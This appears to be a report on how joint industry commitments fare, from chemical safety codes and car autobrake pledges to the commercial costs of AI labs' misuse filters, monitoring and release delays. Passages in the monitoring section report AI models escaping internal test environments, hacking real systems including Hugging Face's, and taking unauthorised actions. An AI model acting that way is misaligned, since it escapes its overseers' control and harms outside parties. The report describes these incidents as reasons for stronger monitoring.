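Joint adoption should stop firms from losing customers to cheaper rivals, because the rivals pay for the standard too. Joint adoption has worked best where the standard cost little to meet and outsiders could see who was keeping to it. Carmakers kept a shared promise to fit automatic brakes in the United States, but chemical companies that joined a safety and environmental programme cut their pollution no faster than companies outside it. Two other agreements, on Amazon soy and on bank lending, collapsed under political pressure.

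### Why members are tempted to shirk

In the earlier example, ten firms share 100 buyers equally and face a standard that raises unit cost from 10 to 11. A firm that adopts it alone loses its customers, but if all ten comply, all can charge 11. If five buyers give up the product at that price, each firm sells 9.5 units instead of 10, but its market share is still 10%.

A firm that secretly ignores the standard still has a unit cost of 10. It can charge 11 like the others and earn an extra 1 on every sale, or charge slightly less and take their customers.

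Firms face a similar temptation when they want to protect their industry's reputation. Suppose an industry has ten firms, and each one that complies pays 1 and improves the industry's reputation enough to add 0.3 to every firm's profit. If all ten comply, each gains 3 − 1 = 2. If one shirks while the other nine comply, it gains 2.7. Every firm has the same reason to shirk, and if they all do, they gain nothing.

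The expected penalty must be larger than the 0.7 that a firm gains by shirking to remove the temptation. This means the penalty must be more than 1.4 if inspectors catch half of all shirkers, and more than 7 if they catch one in ten.

A very large firm may comply even without a penalty for refusing. Each firm's compliance creates a total benefit of 3 in this example, so a firm that receives more than a third of the total will comply even if nobody else does. King and Lenox argue in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that DuPont has so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that it gains by joining even if others free ride.

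*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists the ways an agreement can fail. Firms can free ride by staying out, or by joining and doing little, as the late joiners did in Climate Challenge. They can also join to hide a bad record.

The five agreements below differ in how well they guard against these problems.

| Agreement | Coverage | Who checks | Penalty for shirking | Outcome |
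|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (US chemicals, 1989) | Most of the industry's output, but only about a tenth of its firms | Members themselves; outside auditors from 2005 | Expulsion, unused in the first decade | Still running |
| Automatic braking (US cars, 2016) | Over 99% of the market | Carmakers report; a regulator and outside groups monitor | Bad publicity | All 20 carmakers complied by 2023 |
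| DNA screening (worldwide, 2009) | About 80% of capacity, by the members' estimate | Mostly members themselves | No legal penalty | Still running, with gaps |
| Soy moratorium (Brazilian Amazon, 2006) | The main soy traders | Satellites and auditors | Pressure from campaigners and buyers | Traders withdrew in 2026 |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance (worldwide, 2021) | Nearly 150 banks at its peak | Banks publish their own targets | Loss of membership | Closed in 2025 |

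### Responsible Care

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. King and Lenox report that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little on its own to restore its reputation. In 1989 the industry's US trade association created Responsible Care, a set of codes with more than 100 management practices, and required all its members to adopt it.

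The codes told companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed its own progress, and by the time of King and Lenox's study the association had not expelled anyone for falling short. A board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association was lenient partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors and can make it risky for them to punish one another.

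King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's releases by toxicity, then compared the total with what was normal for a plant of its size and type. Members started out dirtier than non-members, and their pollution relative to similar plants improved more slowly. When King and Lenox adjusted for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the study.

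The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members improved faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted outside pressure onto non-members.

Members might also have looked bad because firms that found pollution hard to cut were more likely to join. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to remove this selection effect by using factors that influence a firm's decision to join but shouldn't directly affect pollution at the plant under study. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but it wouldn't directly cut pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

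In a sample of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel roughly four years of progress. The size of this effect is uncertain. An earlier draft of the paper, which used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, found no improvement among members, and an increase of 7–9% in only some versions of the analysis. The method also fails if a company like Dow applies what it learns in New Jersey to its plant in Louisiana.

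The programme seems to have done more to prevent accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. When they instead matched members' plants with similar ones, the estimated reduction was 0.66 per 100 plants, or about 15% from the same baseline. Members had more to gain from following the safety codes than the pollution codes, because an explosion can wreck a company's own plant and stop production, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people.

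Responsible Care became stricter in 2005, when members began having to get their management systems certified by outside auditors, at headquarters and at plants. Quality Digest reports that they also had to submit performance data for the association to publish. If weak checking had been the main problem, members' results should have improved after these changes.

Two studies looked for this improvement and found none. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. As with ISO 14001, a certified management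 system doesn't guarantee low emissions.

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King is more positive about the reforms, reporting that members had become more likely to have systems that reduce toxic waste. But the research he relies on appeared in 2005, too early to test the certification rule. King also reports that Responsible Care raised chemical firms' share prices by reducing public concern about the industry. So investors may have rewarded members for a better reputation even while members' pollution was falling no faster than other firms'.

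The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, cites its members' safety record as evidence of success. It reports in *Responsible Care* that their worker safety rate is three times better than that of the chemical industry overall. This comparison doesn't adjust for differences between firms that join and firms that don't, and King and Lenox found that members tended to be larger and better known than other firms.

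The studies of Responsible Care measured pollution and accidents rather than sales, so they don't show whether members lost customers to the many firms outside the programme. Even if members kept their customers, that would show little about the cost of cutting pollution, because members may have spent little on cutting it.

### Automatic brakes

In March 2016, 20 carmakers promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all their new cars in the United States. The system detects an imminent crash and brakes if the driver doesn't. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, arranged the agreement with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. The 20 companies sold more than 99% of new cars in the country, according to IIHS (2016), so almost no competitor could undercut them by staying out.

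Each carmaker had to fit the brakes to at least 95% of its lighter vehicles in the production year ending in August 2023. It had to report its progress every year, and the reports named the companies that were behind. All 20 met the target:

| First production year above 95% | Carmakers |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Audi, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla, Volvo |
| 2020 | BMW, Hyundai, Mazda, Subaru, Toyota, Volkswagen |
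| 2021 | Ford, Honda |
| 2022 | Mitsubishi, Nissan, Stellantis (which includes the former Fiat Chrysler) |
| 2023 | General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Kia, Maserati, Porsche |

For several years, the early compliers paid for equipment that some rivals left out. In 2020, Toyota fitted automatic emergency brakes to 97% of its vehicles and Fiat Chrysler to 14%, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). These figures cover production rather than market share, so they don't show whether Toyota lost buyers to Fiat Chrysler. The same report suggests that carmakers increasingly believed customers expected the brakes on any new car. If they were right, a company that left them out may have been more likely to lose sales.

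Some of the slowest companies caught up quickly as the deadline approached. Stellantis had equipped only 43% of its vehicles with autobrake in 2021 but passed 95% a year later, as IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) reports. This suggests that the deadline mattered, though falling equipment costs or the prospect of a law may also have contributed.

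The companies did less where the pledge allowed it. Heavier trucks had a later deadline, and even then a carmaker could meet the overall 95% target without putting automatic braking in all of them. In 2023, General Motors had equipped 98% of its lighter vehicles but only 6% of its heavier ones, according to *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (IIHS, 2023).

The required brakes were also fairly weak. Cars were tested at 12 and 25 mph, and passed if they slowed by at least 10 mph in one test or 5 mph in both. Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, predicted in Associated Press' *Automakers agree to put automatic braking in cars by 2022* (2016) that such low standards would save few if any lives. IIHS still expected the agreement to prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025, because vehicles with these systems had about half as many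 rear-end crashes.

NHTSA eventually decided that the promise was not enough. Its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) notes that most deaths and injuries happen at speeds above 25 mph. The agency therefore required carmakers to fit much stronger systems by September 2029. These must avoid hitting another vehicle at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in the dark. The agency estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year.

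The industry had kept its own promise but fought this rule. Its trade association called NHTSA's refusal to relax the rule "a disastrous decision" and sued in January 2025, as Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) describe in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The court paused the case while the Trump administration reviewed the rule. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying the main deadline to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that current systems still struggle to avoid collisions at high speeds and in poor light.

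The carmakers' success is therefore good evidence that an industry can keep a modest promise, but weak evidence that it would keep a demanding one. Still, the agreement achieved more than publicity alone had for some other equipment. About 90% of new vehicles made in 2022 had automatic brakes, while NHTSA reports that only about 70% of vehicles had electronic stability control or rear-view equipment when those features counted in its safety ratings but were not yet required.

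### DNA screening

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order, mostly for medical and biological research, but a customer could also order pieces of a dangerous virus. To prevent this, a company can compare each order with the genes of known pathogens and check who the customer is. In 2009 several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to do both. The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity.

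Software can check most DNA sequences cheaply, but a person must investigate the orders it flags. Suppose one order in 50 needs an hour of work from an expert who costs $60 an hour. Screening then adds an average of $1.20 to each order, which is 0.12% of a $1,000 order but 6% of a $20 one. As DNA gets cheaper, screening takes up a larger share of the price, and a company that skips it gains a larger advantage. That company can also deliver some orders sooner because it doesn't hold them for investigation.

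Companies outside the consortium can still screen orders, but they haven't promised the consortium that they will. Such gaps matter more for DNA than they would for pollution. If firms that produce 80% of an industry's pollution halve their emissions, the total falls by 40% even if the others change nothing. But a customer refused by one DNA supplier can try another, so a few careless companies can undo much of the benefit of screening.

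The US government tried to close this gap with a 2024 framework that required researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. This would have turned screening from a cost that rivals could avoid into a way to win customers. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed that deadline, and at the start of 2026 federal law still didn't require private companies to screen.

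### The Amazon soy moratorium

In 2006, after Greenpeace campaigned against soy grown on cleared rainforest, Brazil's main soy traders agreed to stop buying it. A later version of the agreement covered Amazon land cleared after July 2008. Traders gave up some supplies, but their main competitors had made the same promise. Satellite images showed where farmers had cleared forest, which made violations hard to hide.

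Farmers quickly began clearing less forest for soy. Gibbs and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2015 that nearly 30% of new soy fields in the Amazon had replaced forest in the two years before the agreement, but only about 1% did by 2014. Stricter enforcement of Brazil's forest laws in the same period may explain part of this fall. Soy farmers could also expand onto cattle pasture and push ranchers into the forest, which would make the agreement look more effective than it was. Even so, Reuters' *Soy Trading Firms To Abandon Amazon Protection Pact In Brazil* credits the agreement with saving millions of acres of forest.

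Many farmers opposed the agreement because it was stricter than Brazilian law, which lets landowners in the Amazon clear part of their property. A farmer could clear land legally and still be unable to sell the crop to the main traders. In August 2025, Brazil's competition authority opened a case against the traders and ordered them to suspend the agreement, on the grounds that competitors were jointly refusing to buy from certain farmers. It later postponed the suspension until January 2026.

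Mato Grosso, Brazil's biggest soy-producing state, passed a law removing tax incentives from companies that took part, also from January 2026. The state grew about 51 million tonnes of soy in 2025, more than Argentina. Valor International reports that three other states, Rondônia, Tocantins and Maranhão, passed similar laws.

Losing a tax break can sharply reduce the profit of a trader with a thin margin. If a trader's profit is 2% of sales, losing a tax break worth 1% of sales halves it. A competitor that leaves the agreement keeps the tax break and can offer farmers a better price. The law thus put traders that stayed in the agreement at the disadvantage that joint adoption had avoided.

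In a preliminary ruling in 2025, Supreme Court judge Flávio Dino defended the state's power to do this. Mano and Brito report his view that companies may privately agree to rules stricter than the law, but the state may use other criteria when it grants tax incentives.

On 5 January 2026, the traders' association, Abiove, announced that it had begun negotiations to withdraw, and the participating companies left too. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* (2026) includes a projection that deforestation in the Amazon may rise by 30% as a result.

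The full Supreme Court ruled on 12 August 2026. Abiove said the decision validated voluntary environmental commitments and ended years of legal uncertainty, but referred to the moratorium in the past tense. Associated Press (2026) concludes that the ruling is unlikely to revive the agreement.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks formed the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in 2021 with support from the United Nations. Members promised to bring the emissions of the businesses they finance to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets for 2030. Keeping that promise could require a bank to turn away profitable oil and gas companies, which could borrow from another bank instead. The alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak, but many lenders remained outside.

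Republican politicians in the United States argued that banks were breaking antitrust law by jointly restricting loans to energy companies. State attorneys general began investigating six large American banks in 2022. An investigation can be expensive even if no court finds that a bank broke the law. Several Republican-led states also threatened to stop doing business with banks they accused of boycotting the oil industry.

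Goldman Sachs left the alliance in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The other five banks followed within weeks. In April 2025, the remaining members voted to loosen the alliance's climate requirements, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer. The alliance closed in October.

The timing suggests that politics prompted the American departures, because competition from other lenders didn't suddenly increase that winter. But the banks may also have wanted to keep lending to oil companies and used the political pressure as an excuse. The 2030 targets were still years away, so most of the lost business was yet to come, as with BP's promise to produce less oil.

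### What separates the agreements that held

Whether members themselves benefit from keeping the promise seems to matter more than how many firms join. Automatic brakes are useful to car buyers, and preventing explosions protects a chemical company's own plant. King describes a similar case at Port Lincoln in Australia, where fishermen agreed to catch less and earned more because the stocks recovered. Cutting routine pollution brings a company less direct benefit. King and Lenox point out that if the company mainly wants to improve the industry's reputation, the trade association can try to change public opinion without reducing pollution.

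Checking compliance helps only if it measures the result the standard is meant to achieve. The carmakers counted vehicles with working brakes, and satellites could detect cleared forest. Responsible Care's auditors instead certified management systems, and neither emissions nor accidents measurably improved.

An industry agreement may need a regulator's backing when members gain little from complying. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which US nuclear companies inspect one another's plants. The institute twice passed its findings to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. But the nuclear industry also had fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so the threat of a shutdown may not be the only reason the institute succeeded.

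Governments can also destroy an agreement that has survived competition. Soy traders competed throughout the moratorium's nearly 20 years and left when state laws made membership expensive. Their exit is stronger evidence that government hostility damages agreements than the collapse of the banking alliance, which was only four years old and had barely begun to test its members' willingness to lose business.

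Antitrust law makes strong agreements harder to design, including any between AI labs. An agreement protects its members best when nearly every competitor joins and members punish violators, but this also makes it look more like a cartel. The legal risk is probably greatest when members jointly refuse to deal with someone, as the soy traders did with farmers. By contrast, the carmakers agreed to add a safety feature, kept competing on price, and had a federal regulator as a partner.

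## What do safety commitments cost an AI lab?

Judging by published figures, safety measures hurt AI labs more through delays and lost sales than through direct spending. Filters that block dangerous requests once increased the computing needed to run a model by almost a quarter, but a newer version adds about 1%. By contrast, Anthropic kept its most capable models off general sale for about four months in 2026. Labs rarely publish what they spend on safety, so some of the costs below are rough estimates.

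### The cost of filtering every request

A misuse filter is an extra AI system that checks users' requests and the main model's answers, and stops exchanges that look dangerous. It uses computing power on every request and blocks some harmless ones, such as a student's question about how a virus spreads.

Anthropic has published figures for two generations of a filter meant to stop AI models from helping people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes the second.

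| | First filter (early 2025) | Second filter (early 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Requests refused because of the filter | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Chance that a task of 100 requests meets at least one refusal | 32% | 5% |

The last row assumes that every request is equally likely to be refused. It matters because AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, can make hundreds of requests in a single job.

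If a lab spends 40 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing to answer customers' requests, the first filter would cost it another 9.5 cents and the second 0.4 cents. The lab could easily absorb the cost of the second.

The added computing fell mainly because the second filter works in two steps. A small check screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger check that uses more computing. If the small check adds 0.5% to computing, and the larger one would add 25% if it examined every exchange but examines only one in 50, the total is 0.5% + 0.5% = 1%. OpenAI described a similar two-step filter for biology in its 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent.

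A low average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group of customers. If a filter refuses 0.05% of all requests, and biologists make 1% of requests but receive all the refusals, it blocks 5% of theirs. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that biologists joke about how strict the company's safeguards are and that rivals sometimes use this to win customers.

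These figures also predate Anthropic's stronger safeguards against hacking, which may block more legitimate work because programmers often need to find flaws in their own software.

### Security, testing and monitoring

Much of the cost of security doesn't depend on how many customers a lab has, so it is a greater burden for a small lab. A lab has to guard its model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because a thief who copied them could run the model without its filters. Security can also slow a lab's own researchers. When Google DeepMind introduced its safety framework in 2024, it warned that stronger protections might slow innovation and make new capabilities less widely available.

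Labs also spend money on safety staff. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. If 150 people move, they would cost $150 million a year, assuming $1 million each. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At that rate, the staff would cost about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

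The true cost is probably higher, because these employees came mostly from the teams that train Anthropic's models and run them for customers. Their salaries don't measure what they would otherwise have built.

Testing is also cheap compared with revenue. Testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break Anthropic's first misuse filter and more than 1,700 hours on the second. At $200 an hour, also an assumed figure, the first round would have cost about $600,000 and the second about $340,000.

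The time testing takes can matter more, because it delays sales. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to examine a new model, whereas one person who tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said testers had six months.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and Accenture, "employee-like access" to its models. Anthropic hasn't said what this costs. Giving this access probably takes up employees' time and adds some risk that secrets will leak.

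Labs also need to monitor the AI agents they use internally. Johnson reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal test environments, and that some hacked into real systems. Anthropic later limited its employees' use of one new model while it strengthened its monitoring. Since employees use such models to write code and run experiments, a limit like this can slow the whole company.

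Weak controls can also delay a lab's work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had to pause model training after an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic paused some training after its model Claude took unauthorised actions, according to Mills and Sabin's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Better security or monitoring might have prevented these interruptions, so a lab that spends less on these controls won't necessarily move faster.

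### Keeping a model from most customers

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic didn't sell access to other customers, and it offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits.

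Amodei later said that Anthropic first had models of this class in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Constantin quotes him as writing, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of the sales it lost. They were probably smaller than what a Mythos-class model earned in its first four months on general sale, because some customers would have bought Anthropic's older models while they waited. If the company was short of computing power, it couldn't have served every customer even without the wait.

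The lost lead may have mattered more. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. So Anthropic's lead over Chinese developers in this one skill lasted about eight months from when it first had the models, and most customers couldn't use them for half of that time.

Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 generally available on 9 June. The company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the model's safeguards sent some customers' requests to a weaker model. Those customers got a poorer answer instead of a refusal. This probably loses the lab fewer customers than refusing would, but the cost is harder to see because the lab still makes the sale.

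Some businesses also disliked Fable's data retention terms. Many companies had arranged for Anthropic to keep no record of their prompts or Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that from 9 June it stored both for 30 days for all Mythos-class models, including Fable, to look for misuse. A bank or hospital that doesn't let suppliers keep its data might therefore have been unable to use Fable.

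Mowshowitz lists data retention as one of several possible reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, along with customers' dislike of some of its other models, a strong rival from OpenAI and a seasonal dip in demand. With so many possible causes, nobody can say how much revenue the retention rule cost.

Anthropic then looked for a less burdensome way to detect misuse. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a system, developed with more than 100 customers, that keeps data in cloud storage that the customer controls. In September, before the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable without any data retention, temporarily giving up some of its ability to detect misuse to make the product easier to buy. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports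 that by late November, business customers could keep prompts and answers on their own servers.

A lab can also refuse a customer entirely. In 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies, which Amodei said in February 2026 had cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. The company's annualised revenue was just over $5 billion when it announced the policy, so a loss of $300 million a year would have been about 6%. The policy was partly about national security, so not all of the lost revenue is a cost of safety. Anthropic later refused the Pentagon's terms for using Claude, which put its government business at risk.

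### What a delay costs

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model, when it learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well it follows people's intentions and values) and the security of its weights. Anthropic, which had earlier dropped a formal commitment to pause, said it could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

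Some news reports mistakenly described this as a six-week delay to a release. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. That pause may cost more, because it holds back models that customers could already be paying for. Amodei gave no estimate of the lost revenue.

One way to judge the cost of a delay is to ask how far AI would normally advance in that time. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Six weeks of progress is therefore worth:

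14 × 6 ÷ 52 ≈ 1.6 points

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when the company released it on 9 November, 5 points more than the previous best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By this measure, the delay cost about a third of that lead. The same method gives a value for Anthropic's other delays:

| Delay | Length | Normal progress in that time |
|---|---|---|
| General release of Mythos-class models | about 4 months | 4.7 points |
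| Pretraining of the next model | at least 6 weeks | 1.6 points |
| Wait before using a new model for capabilities research | 14 days | 0.5 points |

This calculation simplifies a lot. It treats progress as steady, although scores jump when a new model comes out, and it uses the industry's average pace rather than Anthropic's own. It also assumes that a lab makes no progress during a delay. Anthropic is continuing other research, so the model it starts training in January may be better than the one it would have started in November. Leads can also disappear for other reasons. Epoch reported on 17 November that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. Points on the index also don't convert directly into market share, because customers care about price, speed and reliability too.

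Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

These two judgements are compatible. Anthropic's customers may have to wait six weeks longer for its next model, which gives rivals time to sell theirs. But Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, so its underlying progress may be delayed by only a few days. The delay could hurt sales while doing little to slow dangerous AI.

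The six-week pretraining pause might also have cost Anthropic very little. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. No public evidence settles this. Another reader replied that a fake pause would probably prompt an employee to expose it.

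Investors didn't seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan, whereas shares in firms that joined the Climate Leaders programme fell by about 1%. But the rise is weak evidence that investors liked the delay, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, too short a time to show how they normally moved. In the same essay, Amodei also proposed laws that would bind Anthropic's rivals. He said, too, that no security incident had caused the delay, which may have calmed investors after a weekend of rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

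### Two weeks without the newest model

Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The rule allows the company to sell the model during those two weeks, so it needn't cost any immediate revenue.

Waiting two weeks to use a new model could still slow Anthropic's work on later ones. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus is where the company presents using AI to build better AI as its core business plan, and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. During each wait, the lab has to work with its previous model, so it loses some of the new model's help in building the next one.

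Lifland estimates that if the 14-day wait applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results aren't an independent check on Lifland's.

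The delays are short because researchers can carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the promise far too weak. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach dangerous capabilities. Even if each 14-day wait delayed the next generation by a full 14 days, the total delay would be 84 days.

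An 84-day delay would add little time for safety research, but it could cause a large commercial loss. At 14 points a year, 84 days of progress equals 3.2 points on Epoch's index, almost two-thirds of Fable 5.2's lead at release. A lab would lose less if its rivals also waited.

### Which measures also help to sell the product?

Alignment work can help sell a model, because a company that gives an AI agent access to its files doesn't want the agent to delete anything by mistake. A lab that cared only about profit would still do some of this work.

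Security also serves the lab's own interests. A competitor that stole Anthropic's weights would get an expensive product for almost nothing. Monitoring can protect customers too. Anthropic says some misuse involves criminals using login details stolen from businesses, which is hard to spot without watching for unusual activity. But customers can value a safeguard's purpose and still dislike how it works, as with the 30-day retention rule. Storing the data under the customer's control is an attempt to keep the protection without losing sales.

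Outside testing might help a lab win cautious business customers, much as a safety certificate seems to have helped American manufacturers. But this depends on whether buyers care about what the testers examine. A bank may want proof that a model won't leak its data but have little interest in whether the model could help someone make a virus.

Filters that block help with biological weapons are closer to a pure cost. They mainly protect the public, while customers get slower or fewer answers. A lab has some selfish reason to prevent a catastrophe, because it could face enormous claims for damages. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). But the lab would bear only part of that harm, so profit alone would lead it to spend too little on prevention.

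Customers benefit directly from a delay only if the lab uses the time to improve its product. For the lab, the main commercial benefit of a delay may be in hiring. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then "become much more interested" in the practice, he writes. If they adopt it, Anthropic's cost disadvantage shrinks, but it also loses what made it stand out to applicants.

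Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this idea but points out that applicants might praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in. Rivals would then overestimate how much it helps with hiring. He also notes that Anthropic accepts short-term costs for safety on some occasions and not on others. Amodei's examples show that the company has sometimes accepted these costs, but not how often it has avoided them.

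## Have AI labs with stronger commitments lost customers?

Anthropic, the AI lab that outside reviewers rate highest for safety, has grown much faster than its closest rival, OpenAI. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier, while OpenAI's was 2.6 times its year-earlier level. Keeping its commitments has lost Anthropic some business, including a Pentagon contract, but the known losses are small compared with its growth. That growth may have little to do with safety, because Anthropic also makes popular coding tools. It has also never had to keep its most demanding promises, such as stopping work on a model that proved too dangerous.

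### Revenue beside safety grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter controls on AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades nine companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Anthropic came first in the latest edition with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta came fourth, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

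Anthropic published its revenue when it prepared to go public, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives the quarterly figures. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from people who know what it told investors. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports its third-quarter revenue as $10 billion. *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (凤凰网, 2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, gives the earlier quarters needed for a comparison.

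| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | OpenAI's revenue | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | about $3.8 billion | 27% |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | about $6.7 billion | 63% |
| July–September 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion | 63% |

Anthropic's share of its combined revenue with OpenAI more than doubled in a year. OpenAI's share fell from 73% to 37% even though its revenue grew 2.6-fold, because the combined revenue grew about fivefold. Anthropic made all of this gain before July 2026. Over the next three months, both companies' revenue grew by nearly half, and their shares barely changed.

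These shares overstate Anthropic's position because the two companies count sales differently. When a cloud company sells Claude, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its own part of some sales made through partners. The difference may be large. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that in October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. According to Axios, the higher figure counted partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does. That figure is about 40% higher, and raising OpenAI's quarterly revenue by 40% in both years gives Anthropic a share of 21% in 2025 and 55% in 2026, a gain almost as large as the one without the adjustment.

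Google and other companies also sell AI models to businesses, but Anthropic could have lost market share only if the whole market grew more than twelvefold in a year. Since OpenAI grew 2.6-fold, those other companies together would have had to grow even faster than Anthropic did.

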